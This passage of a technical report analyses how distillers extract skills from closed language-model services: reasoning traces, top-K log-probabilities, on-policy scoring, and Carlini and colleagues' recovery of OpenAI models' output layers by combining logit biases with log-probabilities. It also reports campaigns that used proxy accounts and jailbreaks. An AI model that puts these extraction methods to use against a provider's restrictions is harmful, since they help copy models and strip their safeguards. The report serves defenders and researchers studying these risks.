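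A reward model is an imperfect copy of the teacher's judgment, and a student that trains against it for long enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates, as happened with GAD's frozen discriminator. *Rubric Reward Modeling* traces the problem to the reward model's failure to distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. The student rarely writes excellent answers, so the obvious source of examples is a stronger model. A reward model trained naively on these examples may learn to reward quirks of the stronger model's writing, so the paper uses them to write rubrics, which are less sensitive to such quirks. A distiller could therefore want a strong teacher for its excellent answers as well as its judgments.

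A mark alone carries very little information. A preference between two answers gives at most one bit and a mark from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits, however long the answers are. A mark also doesn't show where the mistakes are. If the fourth attempt above contains a false step that didn't affect the result, training makes that step more likely too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), this is why laboratories that own their teacher have it score every token the student writes. An outsider who gets only text can't do this. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported that this method took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

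When a teacher explains a mark, for example by writing "the sign is wrong in line three", GRPO can't use the explanation directly because it takes only numbers. The distiller could break the mark into separate criteria, as Hong and colleagues did, or show the student the comment and train it on a corrected answer. The explanations are also training text, and a student that learns to write them becomes a judge. This is why the Frontier Model Forum counts autograding among the methods that target written reasoning. A teacher may explain at length why someone else's solution fails even if it hides how it solved the problem.

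It is less clear how much the explanation adds. The closest thing to a test is Hong and colleagues' comparison of criteria with overall marks, where the difference was less than one question on a 30-question exam.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which included much besides grading, only slightly outnumber the solutions that Hong and colleagues' teacher model graded for one small student model. That might have been enough to train or check a reward model, but hardly enough to grade a very large model's answers throughout its training.

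### OpenAI's comparison of visible content and exact reasoning

The best evidence on what a distiller loses without the chain of thought comes from OpenAI, which is trying to protect its models' chains of thought. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how cyber capabilities pass from teacher to student. OpenAI was concerned that a student trained on harmless work, such as finding vulnerabilities for defenders, might learn skills that also help an attacker.

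Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final responses, its interactions with tools, and summaries of its reasoning. In the other condition, the student had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks.

IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, also notes that the students with exact traces usually gained more cyber capability after supervised fine-tuning. After further training, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the exact-trace student stayed ahead only when it used the most computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student that had seen only visible content did better. OKDiario doesn't specify the kind of further training, though reinforcement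 learning is the usual next stage. Neither news report gives scores, so the size of the gap at either stage is unknown.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The first result supports this, but the second suggests that a distiller may recover much of what the hidden reasoning would have provided by training more, at least for a student with a small inference budget.

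A finding in *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* may explain why the advantage survived only at the highest computing level. The paper reports that reinforcement learning is better at raising a model's success on a single attempt, while distillation is more efficient at extending the range of problems it can solve in several attempts. It attributes this to distillation pushing the student to cover everything the teacher might write, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates it on what already works. If "most computing" in OpenAI's test meant more or longer attempts, the exact traces may have given the student a wider range of solutions that tests with less computing didn't reveal. The paper argues that defenders should measure this wider range, because later reinforcement learning could turn it into success on the first attempt. On that view, OpenAI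 should worry most about the result at the highest computing level.

But both groups of students learned from more than answers. Even the baseline included summaries of the reasoning, which are a condensed chain of thought, and tool interactions, which show part of the process. So the study measures the value of the full trace over a summary. A student trained only on the final responses would probably have done worse than either group, but how much worse is unknown.

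### The evidence and the denials

Almost all the evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using request metadata and other technical indicators. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for some campaigns, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that no outsider has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm the campaigns. The newest claim, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models, rests on anonymous sources.

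Even complete logs would show only what a company collected. Proving that it trained a particular model on that material would require the training data, because two models can give similar answers without one having learned from the other. OpenAI is less certain about who was involved than some headlines suggest. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of a campaign in July, but wasn't sure whether all the operators were one actor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

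Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of V3 could have learned from them, though not within the stated period. This doesn't refute the allegation, but it makes the lists hard to rely on for which model was used to train which.

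The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The public numbers don't establish this. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than the 200,000 answers Chi and colleagues used to train student models with at most 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other providers, but the agencies give no separate total for DeepSeek.

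Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, but the accusations are about using it without permission.

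### Breach of contract or theft?

In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) described the companies' complaint as contractual. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decided that the distillers had broken its terms of service by training models to compete with its own. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. No court has ruled on the campaigns.

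People who object to the word "theft" point out that distillation is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed services a long-standing grey area and gives examples from American developers. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) raises the charge of hypocrisy, noting that one could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic themselves of training on pirated books and scraped articles.

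This weakens the idea that learning from another model's answers is theft in itself, though it doesn't make it acceptable to break a contract using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that a student can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards, which would be just as true if the distiller had permission.

The US government describes the campaigns in terms closer to theft. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that they "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted by ASIS International. Capabilities can pass through answers and marks as well as through hidden reasoning, so the phrase covers everything in the table above. But Kratsios also described the campaigns' methods, which were proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).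 A laboratory would need neither to train on the GPT-5-Chat answers Microsoft published, or to buy records of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware reports foreign developers have done. A buyer of such records may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

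## The most likely tokens and their scores: an experiment with Qwen3

There is no documented case to study, so the evidence on how much log-probabilities help a distiller comes from open models. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, study an interface that returns scores for the K most likely tokens and hides the rest. They calculate how much of the teacher's distribution remains unknown after such a reply, then train students with different kinds of access and measure how much of one skill each student learns. Their main experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

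### What a top-K reply leaves open

Suppose a service returns the K highest logits at one position. The caller can't see the other V − K logits but knows that none of them is higher than the lowest visible one. Any hidden logits within this limit give a distribution consistent with the reply. Nie and colleagues measure the width of this set of distributions by the largest total variation distance between any two of them. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

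The hidden logits can't change the ratios between the visible tokens, because the softmax divides all of them by the same sum. They can change the hidden mass, which is the total probability of all the hidden tokens. The hidden mass is close to zero if the hidden logits are very low and greatest if all of them sit at the ceiling. Write t for the K-th logit and Z for the sum of the exponentiated visible logits. Hidden tokens at the ceiling add (V − K) exp(t) to the softmax's sum, so the greatest possible hidden mass is

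U = (V − K) exp(t) / (Z + (V − K) exp(t))

U is also the width of the set. If two distributions that fit the reply have hidden masses a and b, their visible probabilities differ by |a − b| in total, and their hidden probabilities by at most a + b. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, so it is at most the larger of a and b, which is at most U. The distance is exactly U when one distribution has no hidden mass and the other has as much as possible.

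With a vocabulary of ten tokens and visible logits of 4, 3 and 2, Z is 82.1. The seven hidden tokens can add at most 7 × exp(2), or 51.7, so the width is 51.7 / (82.1 + 51.7), about 0.39.

| Token | Logit | Probability if the hidden logits are very low | Probability if they are at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 66.5% | 40.8% |
| Second | 3 | 24.5% | 15.0% |
| Third | 2 | 9.0% | 5.5% |
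| Each of the seven hidden tokens | At most 2 | 0% | 5.5% |

The training target for a student that learns from this reply has to lie between the two columns. If those were the only two possibilities, the safest target would give the hidden tokens 15% in total, with a KL divergence of 0.16 from either column. No amount of computation can guarantee a smaller error from this reply alone. When U is small, the smallest error that can be guaranteed is about U/e.

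### Logits and log-probabilities

OpenAI's option returns log-probabilities, which give the caller more information than logits because they can be converted to probabilities and added up. If the three visible tokens have probabilities of 63.2%, 23.2% and 8.6%, they total 95%, so the hidden tokens share the remaining 5%. The caller still doesn't know how that 5% is divided. One hidden token could have all of it, or a different one could, and these two distributions are 0.05 apart. No two distributions that fit the reply are further apart, so the width has dropped from 0.39 to 0.05.

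The difference was just as large in a real model. Nie and colleagues computed U for a Qwen3-0.6B teacher at 3,200 positions in its prompts. With 20 visible tokens, U averaged 0.908, while the actual hidden mass averaged 0.176. U is high because the vocabulary is large. Even if the 20th token is 10,000 times less likely than the first, the 151,916 hidden tokens would together be 15 times as likely as the first if each were as likely as the 20th. No real language model spreads its probability like that, but a caller who sees only logits can't rule it out. Showing 100 tokens instead of 20 only lowered U to 0.809.

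For a service that returns log-probabilities, the relevant figure is 0.176. The paper describes 0.908 as a conservative bound for a harder case. Its minimum KL error of 0.538 per token at K = 20 also doesn't carry over to log-probabilities, because it assumes the hidden mass is unknown. However, a caller who knows the hidden mass may still be badly wrong about how it is distributed among the hidden tokens.

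A caller may also know which open model the teacher started from. If fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, this knowledge would cut the width at K = 20 from 0.908 to 0.492. But in this teacher, fine-tuning raised at least one hidden logit by more than 5 at 21% of positions, and even assuming a limit of 5 would cut the width only to 0.752.

These figures describe one position at a time. They don't cover a caller who combines replies to different prompts or uses logits to infer the model's weights.

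### Training students on GSM8K

To make the teacher, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. This raised its score on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started from the same untuned model, so a student that matched the teacher would gain 40.6 points. The last column below shows the share of this gain that each student achieved. The numbers are averages over three runs.

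| What the student learned from | Training text | GSM8K score | Share of added skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Wikipedia articles | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores | Wikipedia articles | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia articles | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-K scores | GSM8K questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | GSM8K questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| The teacher's written solutions | GSM8K questions and solutions | 43.0% | 96.1% |
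| Written solutions and logits | Both | 45.7% | 102.6% |

On the GSM8K questions, hiding all but the top scores reduced the student's added skill by 44.7 percentage points. That student solved only seven more of the 500 test problems than the student with no teacher, and its three runs varied by more than that. Judging by this comparison alone, revealing only a short list of scores looks like a strong defence.

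The Wikipedia results don't fit that conclusion. With Wikipedia text, the student with top-K scores recovered 27.8%, more than the student with full logits and more than twice as much as it did from mathematics questions. The paper's explanation is that this kind of training preserves the teacher's first choice while distorting the rest of the distribution. With 20 visible tokens, the student's most likely token matched the teacher's 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a rival method that had a much lower KL divergence. This may explain why the student beat the rival method, but not why it learned more arithmetic from Wikipedia articles than from mathematics questions.

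The results on code don't show a benefit from hiding scores either. The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, which raised its success rate from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students recovered 46.3% of the added skill from the top 20 scores and 44.4% from full logits, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Students trained on the teacher's programs recovered all of the added skill. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends more than code on seeing the teacher's whole working, but that's a guess based on one small teacher for each subject.

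### Why a close match did not bring the skill

The student trained with full logits on GSM8K questions closed 99% of the KL gap between teacher and student but recovered only 56.5% of the skill. On Wikipedia text, training with full logits closed 97% of the gap and recovered 15.3% of the skill. A student can apparently match its teacher closely on KL divergence and still lack much of the teacher's skill.

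Part of the reason is that the researchers measured KL on held-out Wikipedia text for all the mathematics students. A score of 99% therefore shows that the student predicts encyclopedia prose as the teacher does, but not how closely the two agree halfway through a solution.

The training text also limited what the students could learn. The students that learned from scores on GSM8K were trained on the teacher's predictions only for the questions. The teacher's skill is in what it writes after the question, such as which quantity it works out first and whether it adds or multiplies, and none of that appears in its predictions for "Anna has 12 apples and gives". It's a little surprising that the students learned as much as they did from full logits on the questions. Teacher and student started as the same network, so matching the teacher's outputs on one kind of text may have moved the student's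 weights towards the teacher's in general.

Averaging the KL divergence over tokens can also hide a serious error. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and the student matches the teacher perfectly on 99 of them. The remaining token decides between adding and multiplying, and the teacher gives the right choice a probability of 95% while the student gives it 30%. The student then gets the problem wrong most of the time, even though the average KL divergence over the solution is less than 0.01 (0.96 at that token and zero at the others).

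If the position of the scores is the problem, scores for whole solutions should work much better, and there is some evidence that they do. *TokAlign* (2025) used the same Qwen2-7B teacher to train Pythia, an older open model, in two ways. One student trained on text the teacher had written, and the other on the teacher's logits for the tokens of the training samples. The student trained on logits did better, by up to 4.4%. Nie and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics.

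No major service sells the access that this student had, which matters for interpreting the 11.8%. Services that return scores return them with an answer, one list for each token the model has written, so the caller also has the teacher's text. Even a caller who could get only one list at a time could pick a token from it, add the token to the text and ask again. Nie and colleagues treat this as equivalent to having the teacher write the answer.

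It is useful for a provider to know how much the scores add to text that the caller already has. In this experiment, adding them raised the student's test result from 43.0% to 45.7%. But the student trained on text alone had already nearly caught up with its teacher, which left little room for improvement, so a stronger teacher would make a better test.

### What the 96% includes

The student that recovered 96.1% trained on 2,000 solutions in which the teacher wrote out its working before the answer, the chain of thought that many providers hide. No student in the experiment trained on answers alone, so the result doesn't show how well a student would learn from them.

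It is also unclear how much skill the teacher had to pass on. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports scores of 59.6% on GSM8K and 36.6% on MBPP for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B. Nie and colleagues measured 4.0% and 2.0% before fine-tuning, and even their fine-tuned teachers scored below the report's figures for the base model. The two teams presumably prompted the model differently. Nie and colleagues' scoring program looks for a number after a set marker and, if there isn't one, takes the last number in the output, so a model that found the right answer and then kept writing would probably fail. Much of what the teacher gained from fine-tuning may be the habit of setting out a solution and stopping, which a student could easily learn from 2,000 examples but would struggle to learn from questions alone.

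The teacher and student also had the same size, vocabulary and starting weights, a match that an outsider distilling a commercial model wouldn't have. When Nie and colleagues paired the 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also from the Qwen3 family, neither of the two top-K methods they tried brought the student closer to the teacher than training without a teacher did. Full logits reduced the KL divergence only from 0.559 to 0.512. Nie and colleagues didn't test whether the student gained any skill from this larger teacher.

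### Forward and reverse KL

These experiments compare distributions with the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which weights each token by the teacher's probability p. GAD's reward lowers the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which weights each token by the student's probability q. The two divergences favour different students when neither student matches the teacher exactly.

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, which the teacher uses about equally often, and one tempting mistake, which it almost never makes:

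| Start of the solution | Teacher | Focused student | Spread-out student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct method | 49.95% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Second correct method | 49.95% | 1.9% | 40.0% |
| Mistake | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Forward KL from the teacher | 0 | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The spread-out student, which covers both of the teacher's methods, has the lower forward KL, while the focused one has the lower reverse KL, as in Chi and colleagues' toy example. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. For anyone who wants correct solutions, the focused student is clearly better, and it doesn't matter much that it uses only one method.

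The choice between forward and reverse KL also determines whose text the student trains on. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, so the teacher's text is the natural training data. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so the student has to generate text for the teacher to score.

### When the teacher scores the student's text

In on-policy distillation with teacher probabilities, the student answers a prompt and the teacher then reads the answer without writing anything. For each token, the student receives a reward, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes as

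r = log( p(token) / q(token) )

where both probabilities depend on the student's own text up to that point. If the student gave a token 40% and the teacher would have given it 80%, the reward is 0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.1%, the reward is −5.99. This is a token-by-token version of the log-ratio that GAD's discriminator can only estimate from text, and raising it likewise lowers the reverse KL divergence.

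Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which a teacher scores a student's response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the tokens that began each misleading line of thought, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

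On-policy distillation can take much less computing than training on more examples. The company, which sells a service for training open models, started with a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that had been trained on 400,000 examples and scored 60% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, but this estimate extends a trend from 400,000 examples to two million. The same post quotes Alibaba's comparison, in which on-policy distillation scored 74.4% on this examination and reinforcement learning scored 67.6%. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of the MiMo and GLM-5 models have also adopted the method.

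It works best on a student that is already fairly good. The teacher can only score what the student writes, so it can't reward a method the student never tries. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains the student on examples first, to make it likely to produce the right kind of text. The lab's best teacher for the run above was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, so this was another test between closely related models. Scores for every token also don't always beat cruder feedback. In the mathematics test by Hong and colleagues, an open teacher's yes-or-no criteria worked better than its probabilities.

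Which method a caller can use depends on whether the provider's service will score text that the caller supplies. Forward KL needs the teacher's most likely tokens, so a list attached to the teacher's own answer is enough. Reverse KL needs the teacher's scores for the student's tokens, as Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* points out, and those tokens may not be on the teacher's list.

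Distillation can use very few scores per position. In one of the two modes described by LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running and training language models, the teacher returns only the log-probability of the token the student wrote at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. A limit of 20 scores wouldn't prevent either method, as long as the caller could choose which tokens to score.

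Anyone who runs an open model can get these scores by passing the student's answer through it once. But if a service scores only its own output, a caller would need a separate request for every token of the student's answer, or 1,000 requests for a 1,000-token answer. If the student's token wasn't among the top 20, the caller would learn only that its probability was below that of the 20th, which still hints that the token was a mistake. A provider can therefore make on-policy distillation much harder by not scoring supplied text, even if it still returns scores with its answers.

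### The bias in a short list

Training on a short list has a less obvious drawback. The natural approach is to treat the visible probabilities as the target and count everything else as zero. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a study from Samsung, show that this teaches the student the wrong distribution. With the full distribution, the gradient for token i is qᵢ − pᵢ, so training settles where the two are equal. With a short list whose probabilities add up to S, the gradient is

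S qᵢ − pᵢ

where pᵢ counts as zero for every hidden token. Training now settles at qᵢ = pᵢ / S for the visible tokens and at zero for the rest. Take the teacher that completed "The cat slept on the" with "sofa" at 66.4%, "bed" at 24.4% and "roof" at 9.0%. A student that sees only the first two learns to give them 73.1% and 26.9%, and never to say "roof".

The Samsung team trained 300-million-parameter students from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The loss in the table measures how badly each student predicts text, so lower is better.

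| Teacher's signal at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.81 |
| 12 most likely tokens | 2.87 |
| 25 most likely tokens | 2.82 |
| 50 most likely tokens | 2.80 |
| 100 most likely tokens | 2.77 |
| 20 most likely tokens, with the hidden mass given to the token that actually came next | 2.76 |
| 12 different tokens on average, drawn at random by probability | 2.75 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 |

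A student trained naively on 25 or fewer scores did worse than a student trained without a teacher. The Qwen3 experiment showed the same effect on Wikipedia text, where naive top-K training left the student further from its teacher (KL divergence 1.183) than training without the teacher did (1.037).

A limit of 20 scores still isn't safe, because the bias is easy to correct. Anyone training a student on log-probabilities can calculate how much probability mass is missing. Anshumann and colleagues added a "ghost token" to hold all of it, which lowered the loss with 50 scores from 2.80 to 2.77. Giving the missing mass to the token that actually came next worked better, recovering 73% of the benefit of the full distribution with only 20 scores. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) similarly reported that keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11, but that the difference vanished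 when the student also trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

The random draws did best, which fits Google's choice of 256 random tokens for Gemma 3. They are unbiased, because an unlikely token sometimes turns up and then counts in proportion to its probability. The draws gave an average of 12 different tokens per position, too few to describe any single position well, but the errors cancel out over billions of positions. Training on them moved the student in a direction only 4 degrees away from that of full distillation, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens.

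Each token that a service writes at temperature 1 is also a random draw from the teacher's distribution. Sequence-level distillation on sampled text is the extreme case, with only one draw per position. Thinking Machines Lab notes that it has the same objective as training on the full distribution. Hiding the scores therefore makes the teacher's distribution harder to learn, but it can still be learned from the output.

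### Students with a different tokenizer

All of this requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, but an outsider's student often divides it differently. For example, the student may treat "120" as a single token while the teacher splits it into "1", "2" and "0". The teacher then makes three predictions where the student makes one, and their vocabularies don't match, so their scores can't be subtracted position by position.

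*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) handles models that split text into different tokens by comparing stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in both. If the teacher gives "1" a probability of 0.9, then "2" a probability of 0.8, then "0" a probability of 0.5, the probability of "120" is their product, 0.36. A student that has a single token for "120" is trained to give it the same probability. The method, known as ALM, groups all other continuations together, with the remaining probability of 0.64.

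Adding ALM gave a modest gain over training on text alone. With an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model as the teacher and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the student, ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions scored 67.2% on GSM8K, and adding ALM raised this to 70.2%. Two older methods for using the teacher's probabilities scored 65.7% and 64.9%, both lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

Grouping the alternatives together loses most of the benefit of soft targets, because the student never learns whether the teacher's second choice was "121" or "129". Other methods match tokens with identical spelling, but *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can suppress important tokens that exist in only one vocabulary and discard useful matches that aren't exact.

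*CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group at NVIDIA, keeps more of the alternatives. In the example above, it fixes the teacher's "1" and "2" and varies the last digit. This gives the teacher's probabilities for "120" to "129", to compare one by one with the student's ten single tokens. Everything else goes into a remainder, much like Samsung's ghost token. Across four pairs of small models, with Llama and Gemma students and Qwen and Phi teachers, this method beat ALM by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average. It also beat distillation from a teacher with the student's own tokenizer, so a good teacher from another family can be worth the extra work of aligning the text.

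The method needs few scores. For a Llama student with a Qwen teacher, using only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens lowered the average result on five tasks by 1.74% compared with full logits, and using 128 lowered it by 0.74%. By that measure, OpenAI's limit of 20 would lower a student's results only slightly, even if the student came from another model family, as long as the scores covered text worth learning from.

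## Recovering the output layer of production models from logits

Nie and colleagues considered one reply at a time. A model uses the same output layer to produce all of its scores, so a caller who combines many replies can learn about the model itself. In early 2024, two research teams combined replies in this way to measure closed OpenAI models, and one team copied the complete output layer of two models.

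### Five tokens and two dimensions

For any prompt, the logits z = W h are a weighted sum of the d columns of the output layer W, with the numbers in the last hidden state h as coefficients. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers can therefore vary its 100,000 logits in only 4,096 independent ways. Its logit vectors all lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space, just as the points on a flat sheet of paper all lie in one plane of the room.

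Take a model with five tokens and d = 2, and suppose a service returns all five logits for each prompt:

| Token | Row of W | Reply 1, from h = (2, 1) | Reply 2, from h = (1, −1) | Reply 3, from h = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | (2, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | (3, −1) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| E | (−2, 1) | −3 | −3 | −6 |

The caller sees the scores but neither W nor the hidden states. The second reply isn't a multiple of the first, so the hidden states must have at least two dimensions. The third reply is the sum of the first two, and every later reply will also be some mixture of them. If a fourth reply gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, it must be the first reply minus the second, so C, D and E must score 6, 1 and 0. The rank of a collection is the size of the largest set of replies in it where none is a mixture of the others. Here the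 rank stays at two however many more replies the caller collects, so d is two.

With a real model, the caller needs slightly more than d replies. Rounding also obscures the count, because a computer keeps only a few digits of each number, so no reply is an exact mixture of the others. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool, handles this by splitting the collection of replies into independent directions and measuring how much the replies vary along each. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows the result for Pythia 1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 replies added a direction. Further replies did not increase the number of directions with any real variation.

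Services that return scores usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. The softmax loses only a constant added to every logit, since adding one leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average from a full set of log-probabilities gives the same numbers as subtracting the average from the logits, so the caller can proceed as before. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), concurrent work on the same weakness, proves that a model's probabilities are also confined to d dimensions.

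### The output layer and the last hidden state

Put side by side, the first two replies in the example form a matrix with five rows and two columns, the same shape as W. It isn't W itself, but W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the two hidden states that the caller can't see:

W̃ = W G

The third reply is W̃ times (1, 1), and it is also W times (3, 0). So the caller has an output layer that works and a hidden state that fits it, but both use different coordinates from the model's own. In general the caller's version of a hidden state is h̃ = G⁻¹ h, and

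W̃ h̃ = W G G⁻¹ h = W h

The scores are the same for any invertible G, so nobody can tell from them which G is right. With a real model, the singular value decomposition gives W̃ from all the replies at once, which reduces the effect of rounding. Carlini and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, the usual design, in which each layer adds its result to the hidden state. The model's owner could rotate all of its hidden states and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output.

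This weakens a distinction in the table of access levels at the start of this report, because a caller with full logits also has the last hidden state, up to the matrix G. For many purposes G makes no difference. For example, any linear classifier on h has an exact equivalent on h̃. The caller doesn't need all V scores either. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that about d log-probabilities contain all the information in the last hidden state, as long as the rows of W for the chosen tokens are linearly independent. In practice they use d + 100 random tokens, because some rows are nearly redundant.

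### The tests on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned full logits. OpenAI's returned only a short list of log-probabilities. But OpenAI and Google also let callers add a bias to the logit of any token. This option has ordinary uses, such as keeping an unwanted word out of an answer, but callers can also combine it with the log-probabilities to get around the restriction. A bias of known size changes which tokens make the short list, so callers can build a complete set of scores from many short lists.

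Carlini's team, with members from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, first tried their method on six open models, whose dimensions they could check. For five of them, the dimension they recovered was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757. They then chose the G that made each recovered output layer best match the real one, and compared the two. The root-mean-square error was at most 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

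With OpenAI's permission, they went on to five closed models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole output layer | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |
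| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team writes that extracting the whole layer also worked on all five models, but the results show a layer only for ada and babbage, two small and rather old models. The team did not run the extraction on the other three, to protect their weights. The evidence that it would have worked on GPT-3.5 is that the team found the right dimension there.

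Finlayson's team at the University of Southern California measured another version of gpt-3.5-turbo that February, for less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 full probability distributions and found that the variation dropped away between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. They nevertheless guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted replies would raise the count.

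That guess is weaker than it looks, because models don't always use a power of two. babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 3,584. Both are multiples of 512, as is 4,608, which falls inside the range that the team measured. The team also guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, which assumes 4,096 dimensions and normal proportions. They note that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could be much larger in total.

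### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini's team had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, according to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't. After the usual 90 days, Google restricted the use of logit biases together with log-probabilities, OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024, and the team published. Anthropic didn't need to change its service because it had never offered logit biases.

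In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer soon reported that a bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities returned. Another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found that the list of top tokens had grown from 5 to 20 by 4 March. A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* explained that the change was made because researchers had been able to determine model parameters from the biased values.

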